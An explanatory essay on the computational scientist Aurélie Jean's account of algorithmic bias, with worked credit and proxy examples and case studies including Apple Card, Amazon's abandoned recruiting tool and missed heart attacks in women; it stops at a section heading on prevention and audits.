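# Aurélie Jean on algorithmic bias: its sources, examples and remedies

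## Aurélie Jean's work and the ideas needed to follow it

Aurélie Jean (born 1982) is a French computational scientist, entrepreneur and author. She builds computer models, mostly for medicine, and since 2019 she has also explained to the general public how algorithms work and how they come to treat some people worse than others. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns inputs into a result. For example, a bank's algorithm may take an applicant's income and debts and return a credit limit. Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in such results. Jean traces it to designers, who choose the data and assumptions and pass their own blind spots on to what they build.

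Most of the cases Jean has in mind involve no ill will. Speaking to the French weekly *La Vie* (de Maupeou, 2021), she described them as collateral damage from algorithms designed to be useful to as many people as possible. Her examples were the lending and hiring algorithms that critics have accused of disadvantaging women.

### Career and books

Jean studied mathematics and physics, then numerical mechanics, which uses computers to work out how materials behave. Her doctorate, at the École des Mines de Paris, was about rubber. *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2020), a reading note on Jean's first book by the French trade body Syntec Numérique, describes the aim as predicting how elastic a rubber will be from how the manufacturer mixes it. Elasticity depends partly on the shape of the carbon particles inside the rubber. These particles are very hard to study directly, so Jean helped write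 an algorithm that simulates them.

She moved to the United States in 2009 and did postdoctoral research at Pennsylvania State University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In BNP Paribas Personal Finance's *Transcription OTW*, an interview from January 2026, she recalls that the financial crisis had left few jobs and that the one she found was in medicine. In that job she modelled the growth of heart muscle in the laboratory, tissue that might one day replace muscle destroyed by a heart attack. Later she worked on head injuries, estimating a person's risk from the kind of blow they took. She spent seven years in American academic research and two years in finance. In 2016 she founded a consulting and development agency for algorithms and data, according to IMS Luxembourg's *Aurélie Jean*, a short speaker's biography.

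Her current company, Infra, applies AI to preventive medicine for women. It grew out of a breast cancer research project that began in 2020. Jean says a cancer has been developing for two to five years by the time a tumour shows on a mammogram. Infra's first model searches mammograms for faint signals that appear before the tumour is visible. A second model estimates a woman's risk of heart disease from the same mammogram.

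Jean approaches bias as a modeller, so she starts by asking what a model's maker put in or left out. A sociologist might start instead with the people an algorithm harms, and a lawyer with the statute it may breach.

Jean's main account of algorithmic bias is her book *De l'autre côté de la machine* ("On the other side of the machine", 2019), which is part memoir and part lesson. The scholar Diana Mistreanu counts algorithmic bias among the book's major themes in *La femme et la machine. Aurélie Jean au pays des algorithmes*. In *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi?* ("Do algorithms make the law?", 2021), Jean extended the subject to courts and legislatures and called for flexible laws that would "tame" algorithms. She has also written columns and a book on love and sexuality in the age of algorithms, and has given many interviews. In the interview from January 2026, she says a good deal about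 discrimination in women's health care but little about algorithmic bias as such, so the books and interviews from 2019 to 2022 remain the better guide to her theory of bias.

### Written rules and learned rules

A model is a simplified mathematical description of something real. A credit model, for example, includes an applicant's income, debts and perhaps a few dozen other facts, and leaves out everything else about the person. An algorithm then uses the model to predict or decide.

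Jean distinguishes explicit algorithms, whose logic people know because somebody wrote it down, from learning algorithms, whose logic comes out of training. An invented example shows the difference. A bank might write this rule by hand: *the credit limit is a fifth of yearly income, minus half of existing debts*. Anyone can read it and object to it. Alternatively the bank could settle only the form of the rule,

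$$\text{limit} = a \times \text{income} - b \times \text{debts}$$

and leave a computer to find $a$ and $b$. These open numbers are the model's parameters. To find them the computer needs training data, which here means past customers together with the limits that the bank's staff gave them.

Suppose there are three such customers, all free of debt, with incomes of 30, 40 and 50 thousand euros and limits of 6, 8 and 10 thousand. The computer tries a value for $a$ and checks it against the records. With $a = 0.1$ the formula gives 3, 4 and 5 thousand, so it falls short by 3, 4 and 5. Squaring the errors, so that large ones count for more, and averaging them gives about 16.7. With $a = 0.2$ the error is zero and the search is over. In general, write $x_i$ for what the bank knew about customer $i$, $y_i$ for the limit that customer got, and $f_\theta$ for the formula with parameters $\theta$.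 Training of this kind looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average error over all $n$ customers as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

This is what Jean means when she describes training as an optimisation over past examples. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained on the same principle, though they use a different measure of error and have, by her figure, up to several trillion parameters.

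The computer in the example calculated from the records that the bank lends a fifth of income. Nobody had given it that figure, and it would have calculated it in the same way if the bank's old policy had been foolish or unfair.

Jean gives the example of a system that recognises sadness in faces. Engineers train it on millions of photographs of people who are sad or not sad, until it can pick out the signs of sadness in a new picture. She says it does this without understanding the emotion. The designers have turned a question about feelings into one about statistics. Jean does not take the example further, but if people labelled the photographs by eye, the system has learned which faces *look* sad to those people, and it will miss the sadness of someone who hides grief well, just as the labellers would.

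For the same reason, Jean distrusts the field's everyday vocabulary. In a passage that Mistreanu quotes, she warns that words such as "learn", "decide" and "listen" are handy but are false friends, because they encourage people to picture the algorithm as something that could reason and so take responsibility. She adds that an algorithm, even a learning one, only does what people programmed it to do.

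That last claim is plainly true of the handwritten credit rule, but less exact for a learned rule. There, people program the search, the form of the answer and the measure of error, and they choose the examples, but they don't write the resulting rule and may be surprised by it. Jean's remark to de Maupeou that training defines the logic of such algorithms *implicitly* is more exact. People are responsible in both cases, but they have to meet that responsibility differently with a learned rule, because a designer who never wrote the rule can't find out what it does by rereading the code.

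Explainability is the degree to which people can work out why an algorithm gave a result. The two-parameter credit formula is about as explainable as an algorithm can be, because a customer can redo the sum on paper. The owner of a model with billions of parameters can print out every number, but nobody could tell from the printout why the model gave a result. Researchers therefore probe such models after they have been trained, for example by changing one input and watching the result, or by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Jean accepts that learned algorithms are not fully explainable, but thinks it would be a pity to give them up for that reason, since some of them detect brain tumours. She expects methods like these to extract more and more of the algorithms' logic.

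### Bias and discrimination

In statistics, bias has a narrow meaning with no moral charge. It is the gap between what a method gives on average and the true value. If $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimate and $\theta$ the truth,

$$\text{bias} = E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every time has a bias of two kilos. A scale that is off by two kilos in either direction, at random, has none, though it is hardly a better scale.

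Discrimination means treating people worse, or giving them worse results, because of a characteristic such as sex or origin, without adequate justification. The scale is biased but discriminates against nobody. An employer's algorithm, by contrast, might predict quite accurately which applicants will take long parental leave, and mark them down for it. Its predictions may have no statistical bias, but the women the employer turns away have still suffered discrimination. So proving that an algorithm is accurate, or that its results are skewed, doesn't settle whether it is fair.

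The two often occur together, and Jean's best example doesn't involve a computer. She told BNP Paribas Personal Finance that doctors long studied the symptoms of heart attacks in men and assumed they would be the same in women. Men tend to feel pain in the chest and left arm, she says, while women more often have jaw pain and nausea. (Jean draws the contrast more sharply than cardiologists do, since chest pain is the most common symptom in both sexes.) As a result, emergency rooms missed heart attacks in women, and some women stayed at home because they did not recognise their symptoms. The skew began with the choice of whom to study, and it became discrimination once hospitals relied on the men's symptoms to diagnose everyone. An algorithm trained on the same case records would make the same mistake.

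"Bias" also has a third sense, cognitive bias. "We all have cognitive biases," Jean said in *Investigating algorithmic bias in tech with Aurélie Jean & Amélia Matar* (2021), a podcast from the business school ESCP, meaning that people see things differently according to their sex, background, language or religion. "We tend to transfer those biases to algorithms," she added, and the resulting technology can reinforce discrimination. In her first book, Jean complains that a university course on the history of computing left out the women who programmed ENIAC, an early American computer. She says there were five and names none of them. Mistreanu points out that there were six, lists their names, and attributes Jean's omission to a cognitive bias of the kind the book describes.

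*Algorithmes* (2019), a report on the subject by the French engineering school Télécom Paris, treats cognitive, statistical and economic biases under separate headings. Jean moves between the senses more freely in her interviews, so readers have to work out each time whether "bias" means a habit of mind, an error in a number or an injustice.

### Neither good nor bad

The Agility Effect's April 2022 interview *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them* takes its title from Jean's view of the ethics of algorithms, which she gave when asked why algorithms frighten people. She added that there is a human being behind each one. By January 2026 she assigned responsibility more widely, to the people who design, own and use AI models, since users can misuse even a well-designed tool. *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI*, an article from the Swiss technology institute EPFL,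 quotes Estelle Pannatier making a similar point, that problems can come from how people use the system as well as from the data.

But the "myth of neutrality" in that title is also an objection to the first half of Jean's formula. Algorithms as a class may be neither good nor bad, but a particular algorithm, built for a purpose and trained on particular data, can be bad. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of developing recruitment software that discriminated against women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies it. If the employees are right, using the software carefully would not have made it neutral.

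Jean's answer is in the second half of the formula, because on her view the software would be exactly what its makers made it. The formula works as a statement about who is responsible for an algorithm, but it doesn't help a company defend one. Anyone who quotes only the first half makes it weaker and more convenient.

### Unavoidable, and useful

According to Syntec Numérique's paraphrase, Jean argues in her 2019 book that biases are inevitable and that we should be wary of them, but that they are the best thing that can happen to a scientist who knows how to recognise them. Mistreanu reads the book more mildly, calling algorithmic bias a pitfall that is hard to avoid.

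The strong version is right for one kind of bias, as the example of the bank's three customers shows. Their incomes and limits lie on a straight line, but infinitely many curves also pass through those three points, and they give different limits for a fourth customer who earns 70 thousand. Because the records alone don't determine which curve to use, somebody has to prefer the straight line before the algorithm can predict a new customer's limit. That preference is a bias in the technical sense. Marnat (2023), in slides for a start-up that works against discrimination in language models, compares this sense with the everyday one. In the information sciences, a bias is a distinction that helps to capture a signal, while in the human sciences it distorts the perception of a fact and influences the decision.

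The usefulness comes from knowing the assumption is there. Under the one-fifth rule, a customer who earns five million euros qualifies for a credit limit of one million, and a bank might trust that result unless it remembers that it chose a straight line. The sociologist Florian Jaton, who studies how people make algorithms, takes a similar view. In a magazine article from the University of Lausanne (UNIL), he suggests that biases may be one of the things that allow algorithms to exist, and that designers should therefore make them visible and align them with the values the program is supposed to reflect.

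None of this makes discrimination unavoidable. Every model needs assumptions, but not every model has to give women lower credit limits. A company that answered a complaint with "all models are biased" would be exploiting the two meanings of "biased". Whether designers can remove unfair gaps is a practical question that evidence can help answer. Toure (2025), in a master's thesis at HEC Montréal, tested several correction methods on a simulated hiring task. None removed the bias entirely, but all narrowed the gap between protected groups and everyone else, by amounts that varied with the situation and the measure of fairness. Jean's own practice fits that result better than the word "inevitable" does. Near the end of the 2019 book, she writes that she continues to track down and avoid algorithmic biases.

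## How bias gets into an algorithm

Bias can enter at every step of building an algorithm, as a team forms an idea of the problem, chooses what the model should predict and from what, gathers training data, and reads the results and decides whether to trust them. The French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2020), lists sources of bias from the intention behind an algorithm through its code to the setting in which people use it and its later maintenance.

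Jean distinguishes explicit from implicit bias by whether the designer knew about it, as Numerico (2021) explains in *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere*, a review of the Italian translation of Jean's first book. A programmer adopts an explicit bias knowingly, for example by choosing a criterion, while an implicit bias gets in unnoticed through the code or the training data. Further biases arise when people evaluate the output.

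The distinction between explicit and implicit bias is separate from the one between handwritten and learned rules. Suppose a bank writes a rule that applicants need five years of unbroken employment. The rule is explicit, but if nobody at the bank thought about maternity leave, its bias is implicit.

Explicit bias is not always wrong. Jean told de Maupeou that in her research on head injuries she refused data from an Asian research group because she knew it experimented on animals without an ethical framework. The refusal narrowed the evidence behind her model, but she could state the decision, so colleagues could ask what the missing experiments would have changed.

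### The designers' blind spots

Jean starts with developers. In *La femme et la machine*, Mistreanu summarises Jean's view, from her 2019 book, that a program depends on its developer's knowledge, view of the world and awareness of having biases.

A Télécom Paris report describes some habits of mind that can affect which variables programmers pick. Programmers may copy a popular modelling approach without checking that it is accurate, hold on to their view of the world when the available data contradict it, or see a connection between two unrelated events. The report's example is a 2018 attempt by Kosinski and Wang to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces. Télécom Paris thinks this attempt probably reveals more about the researchers' perceptions than about reality.

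The evidence that designers pass their own cognitive biases into algorithms is mostly indirect. Psychologists have documented these biases in many experiments, but a designer's blind spot can't be seen in the code. People who attribute a particular skew to a designer's bias are usually inferring it from the algorithm's results.

### Modelling choices

Next, the team has to decide what to predict. An employer wants good staff, but its records don't show who was good, so the team might instead predict who will stay for five years. If many capable women left early because the company used to make life hard for new mothers, the model will count them as failures, even if nobody on the team thought about women at all.

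The choice of variables can also introduce bias. Télécom Paris points out that recruitment algorithms tend to omit teamwork, initiative and emotional intelligence because these are hard to put into numbers. If people with these skills have weaker school results on average, an algorithm that relies on school results will mark down the people an innovative project needs.

The Défenseur des droits notes that some criteria are intentionally discriminatory. The recruitment software in the Alsace case that Boursorama reported would be an example, if the former employees are right.

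Even the measure of error involves a choice. In the earlier credit example, training minimised the average error over all customers, counting each one equally. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that this can hurt a minority because, if most examples come from one group, the computer reduces the average error fastest by fitting that group well.

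Finally, the choice of threshold can introduce bias. Suppose a bank scores applicants for reliability, and reliable men score around 700 while equally reliable women score around 660, because the women's credit records are shorter. With the same model, a cutoff of 600 turns away few people of either sex, but a cutoff of 680 turns away most of the reliable women and far fewer of the men.

### How a proxy works

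A bank can leave sex out of its model and still give women lower credit limits, because other, permitted variables carry the same information. Such variables are called proxies.

Another invented bank has had 100 men and 100 women as customers, all with the same income and no debts. Its staff gave every man a credit limit of 8,000 euros and every woman 6,000. The bank now deletes the column for sex and trains a model on the one remaining fact that differs between customers, whether they have ever worked part-time. Eighty of the women and twenty of the men have.

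To keep the squared error as small as possible, the model has to give each customer the average limit of those with the same work history. For people who have worked part-time, that is

$$\frac{80 \times 6{,}000 + 20 \times 8{,}000}{100} = 6{,}400 \text{ euros,}$$

and for everyone else it is 7,600. Women therefore get $0.8 \times 6{,}400 + 0.2 \times 7{,}600 = 6{,}640$ euros on average, and men get 7,360. A gap of 720 euros has survived, though the model contains nothing about sex. Men who have worked part-time also lose out, since their limit falls from 8,000 to 6,400.

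How much of the gap survives depends on how well the permitted variables, taken together, predict a customer's sex. For a linear model trained on squared error, where sex was the staff's only reason for treating customers differently,

$$\text{remaining gap} = R^2 \times \text{original gap}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in sex that the permitted variables account for. It is 0 if they carry no information about sex and 1 if they determine it completely. Part-time work alone gives 0.36, and 0.36 × 2,000 is 720. If the bank adds job titles, purchases and first names, $R^2$ will rise towards 1 and most of the original gap will return.

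Deleting the column also makes the bias harder to remove. Had the bank kept it during training, the computer would have attributed the whole difference of 2,000 euros to sex rather than to part-time work, and the bank could then have removed the part of the formula that depends on sex. Télécom Paris cites research by Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), who showed that omitting a sensitive characteristic can make discrimination worse. The report also asks how anyone could fight discrimination against women without being able to collect data on gender.

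Real proxies are often less obvious than part-time work. The proxies in Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool included single words in applicants' CVs. Language can also be a proxy for race. Birhane cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that large language models made racist associations with African Americans based on dialect, without any mention of race.

### Training data

Jean told BNP Paribas Personal Finance that training data represent the scenarios in which an algorithm will have to answer a question. An investigator can therefore check whether the scenarios include everyone the algorithm will affect and whether the recorded answers were fair.

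Credit scoring data often leaves out part of the population. As Télécom Paris explains, a bank trains its model on people it has lent to. It has no repayment records for people it refused, people who never needed a loan or people who borrowed elsewhere. If it used to refuse most single mothers, it can't learn from its own files how reliably they repay, even if it collects more files of the same kind.

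Hiring is the usual example of algorithms giving unfair answers. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction*, note that companies guarantee unbiased recruitment while using algorithms that people trained or that learned from biased past experience.

Records can also contain a pattern unrelated to the question. Télécom Paris observes that if every cat in a set of training photographs sits in front of something green, the algorithm will probably learn to detect green backgrounds. It also cites a 2016 Chinese system for recognising criminals by their faces, which it believes mostly separated people who were smiling from people who looked glum because they were in prison.

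Cleaning the data can also add bias. Developers of language models often delete texts that contain words from a blocklist, to remove abuse. Dodge and colleagues (2021), whom Birhane cites, found that this removes a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, such as discussions of sexual health among gay and transgender people. This bias is implicit in Jean's sense.

Once people use an algorithm, it also affects the data that will train the next version. Jean describes this feedback loop on Instagram, where users like pictures of faces more than landscapes and the algorithm shows popular pictures to more people, which makes them more popular still. She uses the example to explain narcissism, but job advertising can work the same way. According to Télécom Paris, women tend to answer advertisements for jobs they think they could get, and algorithms that learn from clicks then reinforce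 the pattern.

### Reading the output

A team may do everything else carefully and still misread its test results. Suppose a test set has 900 men and 100 women, and the model is wrong for 5% of the men and 30% of the women. That makes 45 + 30 = 75 errors in 1,000 cases, so the team can correctly report an accuracy of 92.5% even though the model is wrong six times as often for women.

The same figure can lead the team to choose a worse model. Suppose a rival version gets 4% of the men and 35% of the women wrong. It makes 36 + 35 = 71 errors, which gives an accuracy of 92.9%. A team that compares only overall accuracy will prefer this version, though it is worse for women. Birhane describes this risk when developers tune models by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best overall score.

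Calculating error rates separately for men and women would reveal the problem, although the estimate for a small group is rough. With only 100 women, the true error rate could easily be nine points above or below the measured 30%. The gap in this example is far too large to be chance, but a gap of two or three points could be.

Averages also hide rare but serious errors. Jean mentions a scandal from September 2021, when Facebook asked users who had watched videos of Black people whether they wanted to keep seeing "videos about primates". A few such mistakes among millions of videos would hardly change the overall accuracy.

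Jean told de Maupeou that it is dangerous to use algorithms to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Her reasons are that the algorithms may be biased and that a judge who must act on their output has, in practice, no way to confirm or reject it.

### Economic bias

Télécom Paris classifies biases by their source. The cognitive biases it describes are close to Jean's blind spots, and the statistical biases cover most of what she calls implicit bias in the data. The economic biases, which arise from prices and costs, do not clearly fit her classification.

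The report's main example is a study by Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) of an algorithm that placed advertisements for jobs in science and engineering. Advertisers pay more to reach young women than young men, so the algorithm, which optimised only for value for money, showed the advertisements to fewer women. Suppose a view costs two cents for a woman and one cent for a man. A budget of 100 euros then buys 5,000 views by women or 10,000 by men, and an algorithm designed to maximise views will spend it all on men.

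This skew can arise without a prejudiced programmer or faulty records, since the prices are accurate. Jean could call the pursuit of cheap views an explicit bias, because somebody chose it. But that person could easily have missed its effect on women, which makes the bias look implicit. An investigator who interviewed the programmers and inspected the training data might well find nothing wrong. To find the cause, the investigator would have to check what the algorithm optimises and what each view costs.

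Télécom Paris also counts deliberate manipulation as economic bias. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.4 billion euros for favouring its own products in Google Shopping's results. This bias served Google, but it isn't discrimination in the sense used here because the victims were competitors.

### Is human bias the root?

Teresa Numerico agrees with Jean that programmers are responsible for the prejudices they put into code, but she finds this insufficient. She argues that complex automated systems are rigid and opaque by nature, and that they serve the interests of whoever controls them, often a small and close-knit group of white men from the best English-speaking private universities. The systems' abstractions are also made far from the people whose insurance premiums or parole decisions depend on them. Where interests conflict, Numerico argues, there is no optimal solution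 for an algorithm to find, so handing it the decision is a bad strategy even if its programmers are moral and aware. She thinks Jean sometimes falls back on technological solutionism, the belief that better technology will solve political problems.

Jean has since answered part of this. Seven months after the review, she told de Maupeou that self-regulation had failed because the industry consists of a few very large firms for which taking an ethical stance is too risky economically. She said that social networks have the technical means to stop enclosing users in bubbles of like-minded content, but that their business model depends on those bubbles and rules are needed to address this. In January 2026 she repeated that recommendation algorithms support a business model based on attention, and added that this is not inevitable.

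When discussing social networks, Jean recognises that a harmful system may survive because it makes money. But when she discusses lending and hiring, she speaks of collateral damage, a term that hardly allows for an owner who profits from the bias.

Jean and Numerico also differ over which decisions to automate. Jean's worry about judges and crime prediction is close to Numerico's point about opacity, but she warns against banning uses of algorithms on principle. She supported DataJust, a French programme meant to estimate compensation for physical injuries so that awards would vary less from region to region, with the final decision left to the judge. Whether that meets Numerico's objection depends on how often judges would depart from the estimate.

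Numerico's argument relies too heavily on opacity. A bank could publish a one-line credit rule that served only the bank, and the goal of the job-advertising algorithm can be stated in one sentence. Opacity only makes such arrangements harder for outsiders to discover. Her point about control is stronger, and the advertising case supports it.

Human bias isn't always the root of algorithmic bias if the term means prejudice or a blind spot. Widening it to cover any human choice makes the claim that it is always the root hard to dispute, but then the claim no longer helps anyone decide where to look. Jean's 2026 wording is more helpful because it names the people who own and use a model as well as those who design it. In the advertising case, it would lead an investigator to look beyond the programmers to whoever decided that the algorithm should buy the cheapest views.

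## Judging an accusation of bias: Apple Card and other cases

Jean refers to credit algorithms accused of disadvantaging women. The best-known accusation concerned Apple Card, which Apple launched in the United States in August 2019. The bank Goldman Sachs issued the card and used an algorithm to set each customer's credit limit. The accusation began on social media, but a regulator later examined the bank's data, so the case shows what the evidence on each side could establish.

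### The complaint

In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer, complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie. Telford (2019), in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*, reported that he found this absurd because the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses jointly own most of what either earns during the marriage. Her credit score was also higher than his.

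Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) gave her own account a few days later in *About the Apple Card*. She had held credit in the United States for far longer than David, had never paid late and had no debts. Her tax returns listed her as a "homemaker", but she was a millionaire who paid off her credit in full each month. She objected above all to the lack of an explanation. Apple Card's staff told her "It's just the algorithm" and gave her no way to make her case. A manager who knew about David's tweets then raised her limit to match his, also without a real explanation, which she felt was privilege rather than justice.

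Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, replied on Twitter that the same thing had happened to him and his wife, Janet Hill. His credit limit was ten times hers, although they had no separate assets or accounts. Dozens of other people told similar stories. Sarah Myers West, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, linked the complaints to the long American history of credit discrimination. That history makes the accusation more believable, but we can't tell from it what this algorithm did.

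Dozens of stories cannot show that an algorithm is biased either. Suppose an algorithm that favours neither sex sets card limits for 100,000 couples. In one couple in a hundred, one spouse gets at least ten times the other's limit, and wives and husbands are equally likely to get the lower one. That leaves 500 wives with a much lower limit than their husbands. If a tenth of these wives respond to a viral complaint about sexism, 50 stories appear, while the 500 husbands in the same position have less reason to write.

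Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits*, described a couple with the opposite result. Jen Wieczner had a limit of $20,000, so she asked her husband to apply, and he got $7,500. Their credit scores were almost identical and neither had any debt. This case shows that a large gap between spouses could favour the wife, though one couple proves very little beyond that.

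### Goldman Sachs's answer

Goldman Sachs replied that it assessed each applicant's own income and creditworthiness, so members of one family could receive very different decisions. Carey Halio, chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, added that the bank did not know applicants' gender or marital status. She said that in many of the surprising cases, the applicant's existing cards were supplementary cards on a spouse's account, which may leave a person with little credit history of their own.

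The statement about gender is a weak defence, because proxies can carry the same information. The point about supplementary cards is better, because it gives a mechanism that can be checked. Wieczner and Morris noted that this mechanism, like the use of individual income, could still work against married women. These two factors only partly fit Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's case. A "homemaker" may well have a low personal income, but she said her credit history was longer than her husband's.

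Mak (2019), in *It's This Invisible System of Harm*, asked Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, what evidence would settle the matter. She wanted statistical evidence, among other kinds, which would require the company to define fairness with respect to gender. Goldman's first statements included no such definition and no figures. They addressed the algorithm's inputs, whereas David Heinemeier Hansson had complained about its outputs.

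American law recognises both kinds of complaint. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means that a rule which looks neutral has worse results for one group, without adequate justification. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) explains that the law covers disparate impact partly because lenders and employers could once easily hide discriminatory intent behind neutral-looking practices.

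### The regulator's inquiry

The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry within days of the first tweets and reported in March 2021. According to Banking Dive, a trade news site, the department reviewed thousands of pages of records and written responses, and interviewed applicants and other witnesses. It also analysed the data behind the bank's credit decisions for about 400,000 applicants in New York State.

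According to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, the department looked for disparate treatment and disparate impact and found no evidence of either. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and the department called the decisions "explainable, lawful, and consistent with the Bank's credit policy". The law firm Orrick (2021) adds that the bank already had a fair lending programme meant to keep prohibited characteristics out of its statistical model and to prevent disparate impact.

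The department did criticise the service for poor customer support and a perceived lack of transparency, which had damaged people's trust in the decisions. Approved customers also had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms, until the companies changed this policy during the inquiry.

The inquiry also suggested why so many couples felt wronged. Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination* reports that applicants told the department they expected the same offer as their spouse because they shared accounts. But someone who only uses a spouse's card as an authorised user may have a very different credit record. Most people never have to find this out, but Apple Card didn't let customers add an authorised user at the time, so each spouse had to apply separately and the two could compare limits.

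### What the finding settles

The finding is strong evidence that Goldman did not give women in New York lower limits than men with similar credit records. It is based on about 400,000 applications, while the accusation was based on a few dozen stories from people who chose to come forward. But a lender can treat similar applicants alike and still give women lower limits on average.

Suppose a lender gives $10,000 to anyone with a long credit history of their own and $2,000 to anyone without one. If 80% of husbands and 40% of wives have a long history, the average limits are

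$$\text{husbands: } 0.8 \times 10{,}000 + 0.2 \times 2{,}000 = 8{,}400$$

$$\text{wives: } 0.4 \times 10{,}000 + 0.6 \times 2{,}000 = 5{,}200$$

Wives get $3,200 less on average, but an investigator who compares wives and husbands with the same credit history will find no gap. Whether the rule is fair depends on whether people with short histories are worse at repaying. If wives with short histories repay as reliably as husbands with long ones, the lender is underrating them, and only repayment records would show it. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Telford that women tend to be better credit risks than men when income and other factors are equal. That is a reason to check whether Goldman underrated women, though it doesn't show that Goldman did.

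The result also depends on what the investigator counts as a credit characteristic. At the invented bank that used part-time work as a proxy, men and women with the same work history also received the same limit, but a gap of 720 euros remained. An investigator who counted part-time work as a credit characteristic would not have found that gap.

A smaller difficulty is that the bank did not know applicants' sex, so anyone comparing men with women in such data has to infer it, commonly from first names. Wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. If the two groups were equal in size and 5% of the guesses in each were wrong, a true gap of $1,000 would look like $900, so errors at that rate could not hide anything close to a twentyfold difference.

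The inquiry is less informative about the couple who prompted it. New York is not a community-property state, so the department probably did not analyse their application. The inquiry also did not resolve Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's main complaint, which was that nobody had explained her decision to her, even though the department found the decisions explainable. David Heinemeier Hansson blamed a "black box", but customer service staff may not have had the reasons, or may not have been allowed to give them.

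People still cite the case as though the inquiry had found discrimination. In March 2026, Université Laval's *Trois questions sur les biais de genre liés à l'intelligence artificielle* gave Wozniak's story as an example of lending algorithms that systematically rate women lower. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 92* is more careful and presents the case as an allegation, but the New York data contradict the allegation it records, that men received much higher limits than *equally qualified* women.

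The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), separates disparity, bias and discrimination because people often confuse them. In the Apple Card case, the disparity between some spouses is well documented. A bias against people with little credit history in their own name is plausible, and may affect wives more. The regulator that investigated Apple Card looked for discrimination and did not find it. The case therefore shows a large disparity that a company explained badly, but it is a poor example of a sexist algorithm. Jean uses the phrase "collateral damage" for the lending algorithms that critics have accused. The phrase presupposes harm, which the evidence in this case doesn't support.

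### Amazon's recruitment tool

Jean also mentions recruitment algorithms accused of disadvantaging women, and the page for her ESCP podcast links to the best-known case. According to the Québec news site Pieuvre, Amazon developed software in 2014 to analyse applicants' CVs and trained it on the profiles of people it had hired or promoted over ten years. A year later the company found that the software clearly preferred men. Telford reports that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of women's colleges, and that Amazon abandoned it in 2017.

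The bias entered through the training data, but how is less clear. Telford blames the large share of men among the candidates. That alone would not explain the bias if the software had learned by comparing successful applicants with rejected ones. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, the company hires a tenth of each, and 20 of the women mention a women's club or team. If two of those 20 get a job, the same rate as everybody else, the word "women's" predicts nothing. If the company hires only one woman in 20, the word starts to count against applicants. But if Amazon trained the software only on people who had succeeded, as Pieuvre's description suggests, and scored newcomers by their resemblance to them, a shortage of women in that group could have led the software to penalise women even if Amazon's recruiters had always been fair.

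Amazon found the problem itself, which is strong evidence that the tool was biased. There is much weaker evidence that it harmed anyone, because Telford calls the tool experimental and Amazon has said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

### Facebook's "primates" prompt

Facebook undoubtedly made an error in 2021 with its prompt about "videos about primates". It apologised and switched off the feature that recommended topics. A single prompt like this is insulting whatever the average error rate, so one was enough to show that something was wrong, without data on 400,000 users.

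The cause is harder to establish. The prompt came from a system that suggested video topics, although Cursus' *Extracting Bias from Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes it to facial recognition. Outsiders can't tell from the prompt alone whether the training data contained too few Black people, the labels were poor, or Facebook set too low a confidence threshold for showing topics. But Facebook had reason to test for this error, since Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Jean similarly told de Maupeou that algorithms should be tested before use, as medicines are.

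### Heart attacks in women

The missed heart attacks that Jean described to BNP Paribas Personal Finance began with medical research rather than with an algorithm.

The medical evidence supports a milder version of Jean's contrast between the sexes. Women are more likely than men to have nausea or shortness of breath, but usually along with chest pain rather than instead of it. A woman who took her contrast literally might dismiss chest pain, which would be dangerous.

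Jean's claim that hospitals have missed heart attacks in women is better supported. Women with heart attacks are more likely than men to be misdiagnosed at first. Different symptoms may be only part of the reason, since doctors may also be less likely to suspect a heart attack in a woman. As a sign of progress, Jean mentions that the CHUM, a university hospital in Montréal, has created a department for women's cardiology.

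Missed diagnoses make it hard to check a medical algorithm for bias. Suppose 100 women in a hospital's records had heart attacks, but the doctors recognised only 80 of them. An algorithm that copies the doctors perfectly will find the same 80 and seem to have caught every heart attack, because the records give the other 20 women a different diagnosis. Comparing error rates for men and women would not reveal the problem, because those rates would be calculated from the same faulty diagnoses. The investigator would need evidence independent of those diagnoses, such as later scans or deaths.

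### The Alsatian recruitment software

By contrast, the former employees of the start-up in Alsace accuse it of using AI to discriminate on purpose, Boursorama reported. The company denies this. In Jean's terms, such discrimination would be an explicit bias, not "collateral damage".

Former employees may have seen how the software worked, which David Heinemeier Hansson never could with Apple Card. They may also have quarrelled with the company, so their claims need support from documents. Boursorama's headline calls the unwanted applicants "exotic", in quotation marks. If that word comes from an instruction to the software or a message between colleagues, it would be direct evidence of intent.

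An investigator should therefore start with the code, the written instructions given to the AI and any requests from clients. Those requests matter because a recruitment company may build what an employer asks for, in which case both may be responsible. Outcome figures, such as who got an interview, would matter less than they did for Apple Card, because an instruction to reject women would be damning even if the software had followed it badly and let many through.

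## Preventing and finding bias: design, tests and audits

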